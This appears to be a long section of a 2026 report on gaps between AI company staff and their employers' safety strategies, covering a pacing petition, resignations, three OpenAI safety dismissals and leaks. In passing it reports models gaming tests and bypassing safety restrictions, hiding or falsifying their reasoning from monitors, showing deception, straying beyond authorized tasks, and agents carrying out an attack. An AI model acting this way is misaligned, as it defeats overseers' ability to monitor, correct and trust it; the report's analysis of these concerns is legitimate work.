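The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta, and 18 at smaller developers and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz gave a total of 1,224 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 by August 2. About 86% of the August signatories had therefore signed by the end of launch day. The organizers must have collected many of those signatures privately beforehand, so the total depends partly on whom they knew.

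Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the evening of July 28 with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn counts are rough, because some people never update their profiles and others don't have one. The Google figure has a bigger problem, because it seems to compare signatories from across Google, including a hardware engineer and a security chief in the cloud business, with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. Google DeepMind's real share is therefore probably lower. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, so its share is below 0.2%. Meta's share is also well below 1%, with 62 signatories among tens of thousands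 of employees.

Later signatures can't have changed Anthropic's share much. Even if all 190 people who joined the list between launch day and August 2 had worked there, the share would have been about 13%.

The roughly 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign the petition did not necessarily reject it. Some may never have seen it, and some may dislike signing things or, like Soares, have found it too weak. The bound that applies to surveys applies here too, so if everyone who signed supports the request, support among Anthropic's staff could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

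Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. This may be because more of them worry about automated AI research, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed, or because the organizers had more friends there. The organizers also seem to have concentrated on well-known people. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, compared with about 4% of all staff at the companies Trask counted.

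Of the launch-day signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their names. Many of them worked at Anthropic, where they presumably had little to fear from managers who had signed the same text. They may have wanted to avoid strangers online or annoying a future employer. If so many stayed anonymous on a petition their leaders supported, a petition criticizing those leaders would probably attract far fewer names.

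### What the signatories added

Seventy signatories left public comments in their own words, so the comments are better evidence of their beliefs than the signatures are. Twenty-two of the commenters were from Anthropic, 16 from Google, 15 from OpenAI and 14 from Meta. They are not a representative sample of the signatories, because Meta's signatories were more than five times as likely to comment as Anthropic's.

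Several employees went beyond their employers' positions. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that people may soon urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development". In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Her statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier, although she may think the attempt would be even more dangerous without Anthropic.

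Other comments question particular parts of the official strategies and show belief gaps that are fairly well informed. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, was optimistic that a solution exists but could not see how competition between AI companies alone would produce it. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on competition to spread good safety practices, so Cloud apparently thinks that strategy is not enough. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". Frontier safety frameworks depend heavily on such tests.

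Some signatories were more cautious about slowing down. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer at Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Moore and Carroll both work at OpenAI and signed the same sentence, but they would probably disagree about almost any actual proposal to slow down.

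The employees might not agree on what slowing down means. Grace Atwood, who is on Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that it "does not mean decrease pace of research and development" but putting more of the industry's abilities into safety research. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, asked for much more clarity about what deliberate pacing is. An employer that asked staff whether they support pacing would therefore find that a large majority do, but learn very little about what they want the company to do.

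The comments contain almost no evidence of a conduct gap. Atwood complained that safety gets momentary attention before everyone goes back to the race, and her colleague Jeremy Hadfield said he had seen competition pressure companies to cut corners, but both were writing about the industry in general. Swante Scholz at Google went further than most, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", but that breaks no published rule. None of the 70 commenters mentions a provision of an employer's safety framework or accuses the company of violating one, though a public statement that people sign by name alongside their bosses is a bad place to make such an accusation.

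### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, signed the petition in July as an Anthropic employee. On September 8 he resigned in a series of posts on X, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Having worked at both companies, he also compared their staff. Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were stuck in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Nolan left out "many" when she quoted the sentence about OpenAI, so readers of her article might have thought he meant the staff in general.

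The claim about OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any of the four gaps. It sounds closer to the difference Argyris and Schön found between what people say guides them and what actually does. It isn't necessarily a knowledge gap, because someone who hasn't internalized a danger may still be able to describe it correctly. If these employees privately think the official warnings are exaggerated, they have the opposite belief gap from Coxon's, because they worry less than their company's published strategy implies they should. People with this view rarely write public letters, so they are mostly missing from the public record of staff opinion.

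OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had used the same word two days earlier. He wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His remark and Coxon's suggest that senior people at OpenAI may be more worried than many of those who work for them. Two remarks can't establish that, though, and Pachocki may have been thinking of people at other companies.

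Coxon's statements about Anthropic show a belief gap of his own, because he rejected the company's strategy rather than accusing its staff of misunderstanding it. He called the decision to accept the race "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should make alone. His is the most famous accusation of irresponsibility against Anthropic, but it does not include a claim that the company broke its own rules. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call the safety work at either company fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would do so later because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

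By his account, Coxon spent three years at the two companies but only four months of that at Anthropic, so he was better placed to judge OpenAI. He worked on pretraining at both and may have seen little of how either company applied its safety framework. He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously, so his case fits the prediction that the strongest doubts come from people who join for the mission, although he left over a strategy that Anthropic had already adopted when he arrived.

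### Replies from Anthropic

Several of Coxon's former colleagues replied in public, and none of those who drew attention said he was wrong about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

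Hubinger's number is an opinion, and it is high but not extraordinary in the field. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's remark about the plan is more useful, because it concerns something he knows first-hand and most outsiders don't.

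Marks, replying in a personal capacity, described the plan slightly differently. He wrote that, to the extent that there is one, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. This is probably the closest an Anthropic employee has publicly come to taking Sull's recall test, and the answer doesn't much resemble the company's policy, which lists capability thresholds. That doesn't mean Marks or Hubinger is unaware of the policy. They seem to use "plan" to mean a method that could be expected to work on superintelligence, whereas in the policy it means the steps the company intends to take next, so an executive who said that Anthropic had a plan and a researcher who said that it did not could both be telling the truth.

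The company's official response has the same problem. According to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could be true even if Hubinger is right, since even the industry's best safeguards may be inadequate.

Marks also wrote of AI developers in general that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, the gap between leaders and staff is the reverse of the one in hospitals, where managers saw fewer safety problems than nurses did. The two patterns are compatible, because a senior researcher can be very worried about AI and still have too much confidence in how well the company handles it.

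Several things could explain the pattern Marks describes. Senior people may know more about what unreleased models can do. Many of them joined when AI companies were small and mostly attracted people who were already worried, while later recruits may have come for the salary or the engineering. Marks works on safety, so the senior people he talks to may share his interests. A company could tell these explanations apart by asking the same question of senior and junior staff who joined in the same year and work in the same department.

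On September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reports. They agreed mostly about the danger. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, but in an essay published the day before the interview, Amodei argued that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought a private company should not make such decisions, but Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had changed nothing. That judgment now looks too harsh, because Anthropic has since delayed its next pretraining run, although there is no evidence that Coxon's resignation was the reason.

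Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Amodei had all signed the petition. They apparently agree that AI could kill everyone and that the world needs a way to slow down. They disagree about what a company should do until the world has one, and Coxon disagreed strongly enough to leave. A survey about the danger alone would not have shown this disagreement.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers sound measured in public but express greater fear in private, a claim that would matter more if it were well supported. If he is right, the official strategy understates the fears of the people who wrote it, and staff who take it at face value will be less worried than their leaders. But Amodei and Hubinger expressed their fears in public within days, and Gizmodo reports that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

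### Other departures

People had been leaving AI developers with similar warnings for more than three years. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, Lichtenberg recalls. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over safety. Jan Leike left the same month and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few weeks later, current and former employees asked for better protection for such warnings in the "right to warn" letter. Miles Brundage also left OpenAI, and the company disbanded its AGI readiness team, according to The Obsolete Newsletter.

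Leike described a conduct gap. OpenAI had told the public that safety was a priority, but he thought its actions showed otherwise. He did not object to building frontier AI itself, and he joined Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed the petition in July 2026. Hinton's departure is much weaker evidence about gaps between staff and official strategy, because he was mainly warning about the technology.

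Two people who resigned in February 2026 also raised concerns about conduct, but neither cited a specific breach of a safety framework. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote in his farewell letter of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and of constant pressure on employees to set aside what matters most, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He gave no example that an outsider could check, and the letter also described a world in peril from many crises besides AI. He resigned at least eleven days before Anthropic dropped its promise to halt, so he was not reacting to the published change, though he might have known it was coming.

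Zoë Hitzig, who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, said in The New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about the company's direction, according to Future Humanism (2026). People tell ChatGPT a great deal about themselves, and she feared that ads in the chatbot based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She also thought OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using the product. Whether these are safety complaints depends on how "safety" is defined. The Preparedness Framework covers more severe dangers, so OpenAI could comply with it fully and still do everything Hitzig feared.

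David Robinson was better placed than any of these people to compare OpenAI's published claims with its practice, because he had led the writing of its safety reports. He had resigned by early October 2026 and described the company's culture as "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had paused some training in August, but that pause followed an incident that had become public, and a company can respond well to one emergency while its everyday habits remain poor. "Broken" could refer to any of the gaps this report covers. Robinson's account would be most useful on a narrower question, such as whether a test result had ever changed between the laboratory and the published version.

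### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think employees who call AI a threat to humanity are advertising it, since the warning implies that the product is very powerful. Huamani (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Employees who owned shares therefore had a financial reason to make the technology sound important. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt.

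His finances support him on this point. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused the company of irresponsibility, which was unlikely to raise their value. He did want attention. Paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He therefore planned the announcement with some care, but people with sincere warnings do that too.

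The employees who replied to him kept their jobs and their shares, so the suspicion is more plausible in their case. But only some of what they said would help sell anything. The claim that AI might soon be able to kill everyone could impress an investor, but the claim that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence is bad publicity for a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. Statements like the second deserve more weight as evidence of what staff believe, because they go against the speaker's interest.

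The computer scientist Cal Newport offers a different explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He accuses the companies of bragging, but mainly blames an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow type of AI agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If he is right about revenue, commercial motives can't explain much of what the companies are doing, which weakens the marketing theory.

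Newport also doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. Even if he is right, the evidence on gaps is unaffected, because it depends on what staff believe, whether or not it is true. But he misdescribes those beliefs when he writes that the Anthropic employees declared no interest in stopping. Marks had written that many staff desperately want to slow down.

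### Who speaks and who leaves

Coxon's first post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Sharma's resignation drew about a million. Lichtenberg warns against treating that difference as a sign that Coxon was more credible. He cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton are weaker evidence than three separate interviews would have been, because each was responding to the same post and could see what others had written. But the three were not simply following the crowd, since Hubinger and Marks had signed the petition six weeks earlier and Anthropic's staff had been telling journalists about the same fears since 2023.

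A larger problem is that the employees who speak publicly don't represent all staff. Those who spoke up in September were mostly safety researchers or, like Coxon, worked closely on the models. Engineers who think the danger is exaggerated, and staff who think the safety framework is working as intended, have little reason to resign or write to a newspaper. Anyone who believes the company has broken a specific commitment may need confidential documents to prove it. Public testimony is therefore likely to overrepresent belief gaps and underrepresent conduct gaps. It will rarely reveal knowledge gaps, because people don't know which rules they have failed to learn.

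Departures can also change the gaps themselves. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to leave, as Coxon had. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees doubt its safety strategy and half of them take this advice. The share of doubters falls from 20% to 11% (100 of 900) without anyone changing their mind. The company's next staff survey would show more confidence in the strategy, but the company would have lost many of the people most likely to notice problems. Bengio's advice might still be good if the departures slowed the company down or persuaded it to change course. A developer that wanted to know whether employees had actually changed their minds would have to count the people who left and ask them why.

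## Leaked messages, anonymous sources and the OpenAI dismissals

The employees who signed the petition or announced their resignations on X wanted the public to hear them. Those who argue with their bosses on Slack, a workplace messaging service, are normally talking only to colleagues, so they can be blunter and more specific. Outsiders see these arguments only when somebody leaks them, or when a falling-out leads both sides to explain themselves in public. Both happened at OpenAI in 2026.

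### The president's political donation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the group formed in 2025 to elect pro-AI candidates and has campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI or data centers. The group said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

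Some OpenAI employees saw Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman said that he gave the money in a personal capacity and did not agree with everything the group spent it on. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites one employee's account of a tense meeting in May, where employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's connection to the group. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported a bill in Illinois that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

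*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, says that on June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post. The post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI, and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He had given it $25 million and said he had no plans to give more "at this time". He never said so publicly, and outsiders learned of it only when The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on September 30.

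Semafor credited the employees in its headline, and they probably did make a difference, since Brockman himself mentioned the effect on them. But the second $25 million was due by the end of March and was already overdue when staff confronted Lehane in May. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an obvious interest in that explanation. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

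OpenAI's positions on legislation changed too. It dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill, endorsed a much stronger one, and later backed a California bill on independent audits. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), employees said they had helped push the company in this direction. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the speed of the company's technological progress ultimately drives its positions. Both explanations may be partly true, and leaked messages can't settle the matter unless they include the executives' own discussions.

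The employees who objected perceived a conduct gap. OpenAI's stated mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, but Brockman, its president, was funding campaigns against politicians who wanted to regulate AI. This was a conduct gap only if Brockman's money counts as OpenAI's conduct, and even people close to Leading the Future disagreed about that. Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had given any money. At least one prominent employee, who posts under the pseudonym Roon, took OpenAI's side and, according to Obsolete, called it a mistake to equate the super PAC with OpenAI's own global affairs team.

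The June post pleased several employees, including the technical researcher Shantanu Jain, who said staff could now show it to congressional aides. But the post did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. OpenAI acknowledges that he did, but says he is no longer involved. An employee who relied on the post would have known less about the company's links to the group than a reader of Transformer. A quiz on published policy would not reveal this gap, because the gap concerns the company's actions.

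Curi attributes much of the employees' influence to a small number of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, who are so hard to replace that they can criticize company strategy on X and keep their jobs. Their freedom to speak complicates the prediction that equity pay hides belief gaps. Unvested shares may well keep an ordinary engineer quiet, but a researcher whom every competitor wants to hire has much less to fear, and Curi notes that top researchers also get favorable vesting schedules. So when staff pressure changes a company's policy, the change mainly reflects what its least replaceable people wanted.

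### Three dismissals in October

The day after the Times reported Brockman's decision, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

The background to the dismissals was the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. METR published its report in late August. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, published leaked information about a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators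 continuing access similar to an employee's. The dismissals came less than three weeks later.

At first OpenAI said only that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, recounts. On October 8 they published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defended their conduct and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also posted on X about what the company had told them when it dismissed them:

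| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from material before sending it |
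| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she clicked on the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed these reasons or given its own reason for each firing. In an October 9 statement, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

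Some details of the employees' accounts fit what the company has said. In an early statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI mentioned policies on "accessing" information as well as handling it, which is consistent with Wang's story about the email. OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This suggests their work with the group was part of the complaint, as Korbak says, but not all of it. When Fortune asked, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the firings with METR, which has declined to comment.

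Neither side has published the rules the three allegedly broke or what they shared, which are the most important facts. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reasons to protect such details, especially from attackers, and no public evidence shows that anything they shared revealed a hidden safety failure. The three deny being the source for The Information's article and say the article damaged their own attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits.

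Balesni called the firings pretextual and thought OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. That would explain why the company chose people who worked closely with outsiders, and perhaps why Korbak got nothing in writing. But many OpenAI employees had criticized the company's leaders and apparently kept their jobs. By the three researchers' own count, 394 had signed the pacing petition, and others had funded a political campaign against the company's president. If OpenAI wanted to punish dissent, it could have chosen more outspoken critics. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent, but if the company's account is true, they mainly show how it treats mishandled information. The public evidence isn't good enough to choose between these accounts.

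### Did they know the rules?

The three write that Korbak co-authored OpenAI's safety strategy. If so, he is very unlikely to have been unfamiliar with it. But a company's rules on confidential information are usually in different documents. The strategy may encourage staff to work with outside experts, while a separate policy restricts what staff can tell those experts. Someone could know the strategy thoroughly and still misjudge what the policy allows.

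The researchers may have knowingly broken clear rules, in which case there was no knowledge gap. They may have been unaware of rules that were clear on paper, or interpreted them differently from the company. Or there may have been no settled rule when they acted, in which case even a perfectly informed employee could not have known what OpenAI would later punish.

Korbak and colleagues argue for something like the third. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". This is plausible. Kaufman observed that superiors can write rules in advance only for situations they have learned to expect, and OpenAI had never before had to let outsiders investigate an attack by its own agents. The argument fits Korbak's case better than Balesni's. Balesni's disputed contacts concerned an agreement between companies to keep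 their models monitorable. He says that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and checked in with his managers throughout. Those conversations should have left records. Wang's case, as she describes it, has nothing to do with outside experts.

In the letter, the three write that "if" conduct considered normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess where the line is. That would follow, but they do not quite assert that OpenAI fired them for conduct it had previously accepted, and the two sides disagree about whether it did.

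The two sides also seem to be arguing about different things. The three researchers appeal mostly to norms, meaning how people at OpenAI usually worked with outside safety groups, while OpenAI appeals to policies and procedures. Both can be right if colleagues routinely shared material that a written policy barred them from sharing. That would be an ordinary case of policy–practice decoupling, which nobody had objected to until the company started enforcing the policy. Claude Ferguson could support his case against the Forest Service with its own manual, but the three researchers cite no written rule that permitted what they did, and OpenAI has not quoted one that forbade it.

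OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed. One recommendation was that OpenAI should "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". Agreeing with this slightly weakens OpenAI's claim that the policies it enforced are clear, because it suggests the company accepts that its rules about collaboration could be clearer. The two positions are still compatible, since rules about handling documents can be clear even if rules about collaboration are not.

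OpenAI could find out how clear its rules were by describing a few cases to the staff who deal with evaluators. It could ask whether a researcher may delete the customers' names from a log of an agent's actions and send it to METR without first asking a lawyer, or whether she may describe a model's architecture in a phone call if METR has signed a confidentiality agreement. "Clear" would be a fair description if nearly everyone gave the answers that the policy's writers intended, but not if the answers were evenly split, even if the three researchers had broken some other rule that everyone understood. The questions would have to be about the policy as it stood in the summer, but after such a public dispute many people would probably remember it as stricter than it was.

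The effect on colleagues does not depend much on who is right. Wang wrote that those still at OpenAI would conclude that they "could be next, without being told why". The research leader's memo assured them that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". An employee who has read both and doesn't know the facts still has to decide whether to call METR about something worrying. The safest choice for her career is to say nothing, and if many people make it, the result is organizational silence. OpenAI may have legal or security reasons not to publish details of the case, but it could publish the rule. No survey has measured whether its staff became more cautious. (Whether the law protected what the three did is a separate question.)

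### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. She had more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers would find a technical solution, but others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

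The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Developers monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting, but the most advanced models have begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. The three dismissed researchers had warned in October, under their own names, that models were becoming harder to monitor. They quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who shared their concern and had called the ability to monitor models' reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

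An employee who believes that a model is too dangerous to release may simply be applying the official strategy, since frontier safety frameworks exist partly to stop such releases. Her view becomes a belief gap if she thinks that the model would pass the company's tests anyway, or that no later version could be safe enough. The second view would be especially hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. According to Mills, people at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees had expected would happen with models that can do AI research.

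The complaints about executives are clearer evidence of a gap. Employees who knew what releasing these models could mean told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Multiple employees of frontier companies thought that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. The first complaint is only a prediction of a conduct gap, much like Coxon's fear that Anthropic would cut corners later. The second seems to conflict with Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are the most worried, although Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers rather than executives. Altman and Amodei have both spoken publicly about the danger, so "out of touch" presumably means that they underestimate how bad the situation already is inside their own laboratories.

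OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also pointed to the recent pretraining delay, which allowed for more security work. Neither company disputed that employees have these doubts. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because unreleased models were responsible for it.

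"Many employees" can't be turned into a number. About 16,000 people listed Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn in July, and two dozen is about 0.15% of them. Mills also spoke to people outside the two companies, so some of her sources may not work at either. But her sources described debates among their colleagues, so the doubters could far outnumber the people who spoke to her. An insider's impression of what colleagues think is useful evidence, but people tend to talk most with those who agree with them.

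### The model OpenAI held back

Two months before the Axios report, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 28, 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's worried employees would presumably want this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

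On this occasion at least, OpenAI followed its own safety policy, which is good evidence against the view that its standards are only for show. The company ran a test, the model failed, and the company gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. If OpenAI had adopted its tests mainly to satisfy outsiders, Meyer and Rowan would expect it to avoid such inconvenient results or find a reason to ignore them.

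But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results while it was under intense scrutiny from politicians and the press over its agents' attacks. A company might enforce its rules strictly then and relax them later. A decision not to release a model also doesn't settle how the company's own staff may use it. The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. To judge whether OpenAI applied the standard as strictly to that model, an outsider would want to see both models' scores against the same passing mark.

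OpenAI's staff must have known about the shelved model by then, but it didn't prevent the fears that Mills reported. They may have expected executives to behave differently when more money was at stake, or worried about stronger models that the existing tests could not assess.

### How a disagreement becomes a leak

An internal argument reaches the public only if someone inside wants outsiders to know about it, can pass it on without too much risk, and finds a journalist who considers it interesting. Each of these conditions makes conflict more likely to leak than agreement. An employee who thinks a launch review went well has no reason to send the minutes to a reporter, and few reporters would publish them.

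A company judged by its leaks can seem much worse than it is. Suppose a company makes 100 safety decisions in a year and breaks its own rules in five of them. If insiders leak 40% of the violations but only 1% of the other decisions, the press will hear about two violations and roughly one decision that followed the rules. About two thirds of the leaked decisions will be violations, compared with 5% of all decisions. The two leaked violations would still be real, though, and the company would be wrong to dismiss them as unrepresentative gossip.

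Leaks also overrepresent certain people and subjects. Researchers with a public following know journalists, while most salespeople and recruiters don't. A fight over a president's donation is easy to explain, but a dispute about whether a test was hard enough may take pages of technical background. Arguments on Slack are easier to leak than spoken ones because they leave a written record. Leaks are as unlikely as public statements to reveal a knowledge gap. They could in principle be better at exposing conduct gaps, because a leaked document can show what a company decided and when. So far, though, the documents leaked at OpenAI have mostly been about politics and personnel, and Mills's sources mostly described fears about the future.

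Companies also choose which internal documents to share with outsiders. OpenAI gave NPR the memo in which its research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The memo shows what the leader told staff, but OpenAI would be unlikely to have shared it if it were damaging. Brockman's Slack message reached the press without his permission, which makes it somewhat more trustworthy, though he knew that thousands of colleagues could read it and that one might leak it.

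The dismissals may change what employees leak. If employees now believe that handling information carelessly can end their careers, those with mild doubts will probably stop talking to reporters first, while those convinced that a catastrophe is coming, or about to leave anyway, will continue. The remaining leaks would then sound more alarming even if opinion inside the company had not changed. If the leaks stopped altogether, executives might mistake employees' caution for satisfaction.

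## Safety frameworks and outside reviews: how internal oversight depends on staff

When employees stop speaking up, a company also loses some of the evidence that its safety framework depends on. Automated tests provide part of that evidence, but the strongest models now pass many of them, so Anthropic, for example, supplements the tests by asking its staff what a model can do. Developers also need staff to notice problems, report broken rules and object when a release looks unsafe.

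### What can go wrong at each step

Any of the four gaps can interfere with any of these tasks:

| Task | Knowledge gap | Meaning gap | Belief gap | Conduct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model may have reached a threshold | Staff see the result but don't know it matters | They compare it with a different threshold from the official one | They think the threshold is arbitrary and don't mention it | They saw managers ignore the last warning |
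| Answer a survey that the company uses as evidence | They guess what the threshold is | They answer a different question from the one the company asked | They shade their answers toward the outcome they want | They give the answer they think managers have already settled on |
| Report a breach of the framework | They don't recognize the breach | They and their managers disagree about whether it was one | They think the rule wasn't worth keeping | They assume that breaches are normal |
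| Challenge a release | They don't know who can stop it | They call the model safe because it answers customers well | They object to every release, and managers stop listening | They expect managers to overrule them |

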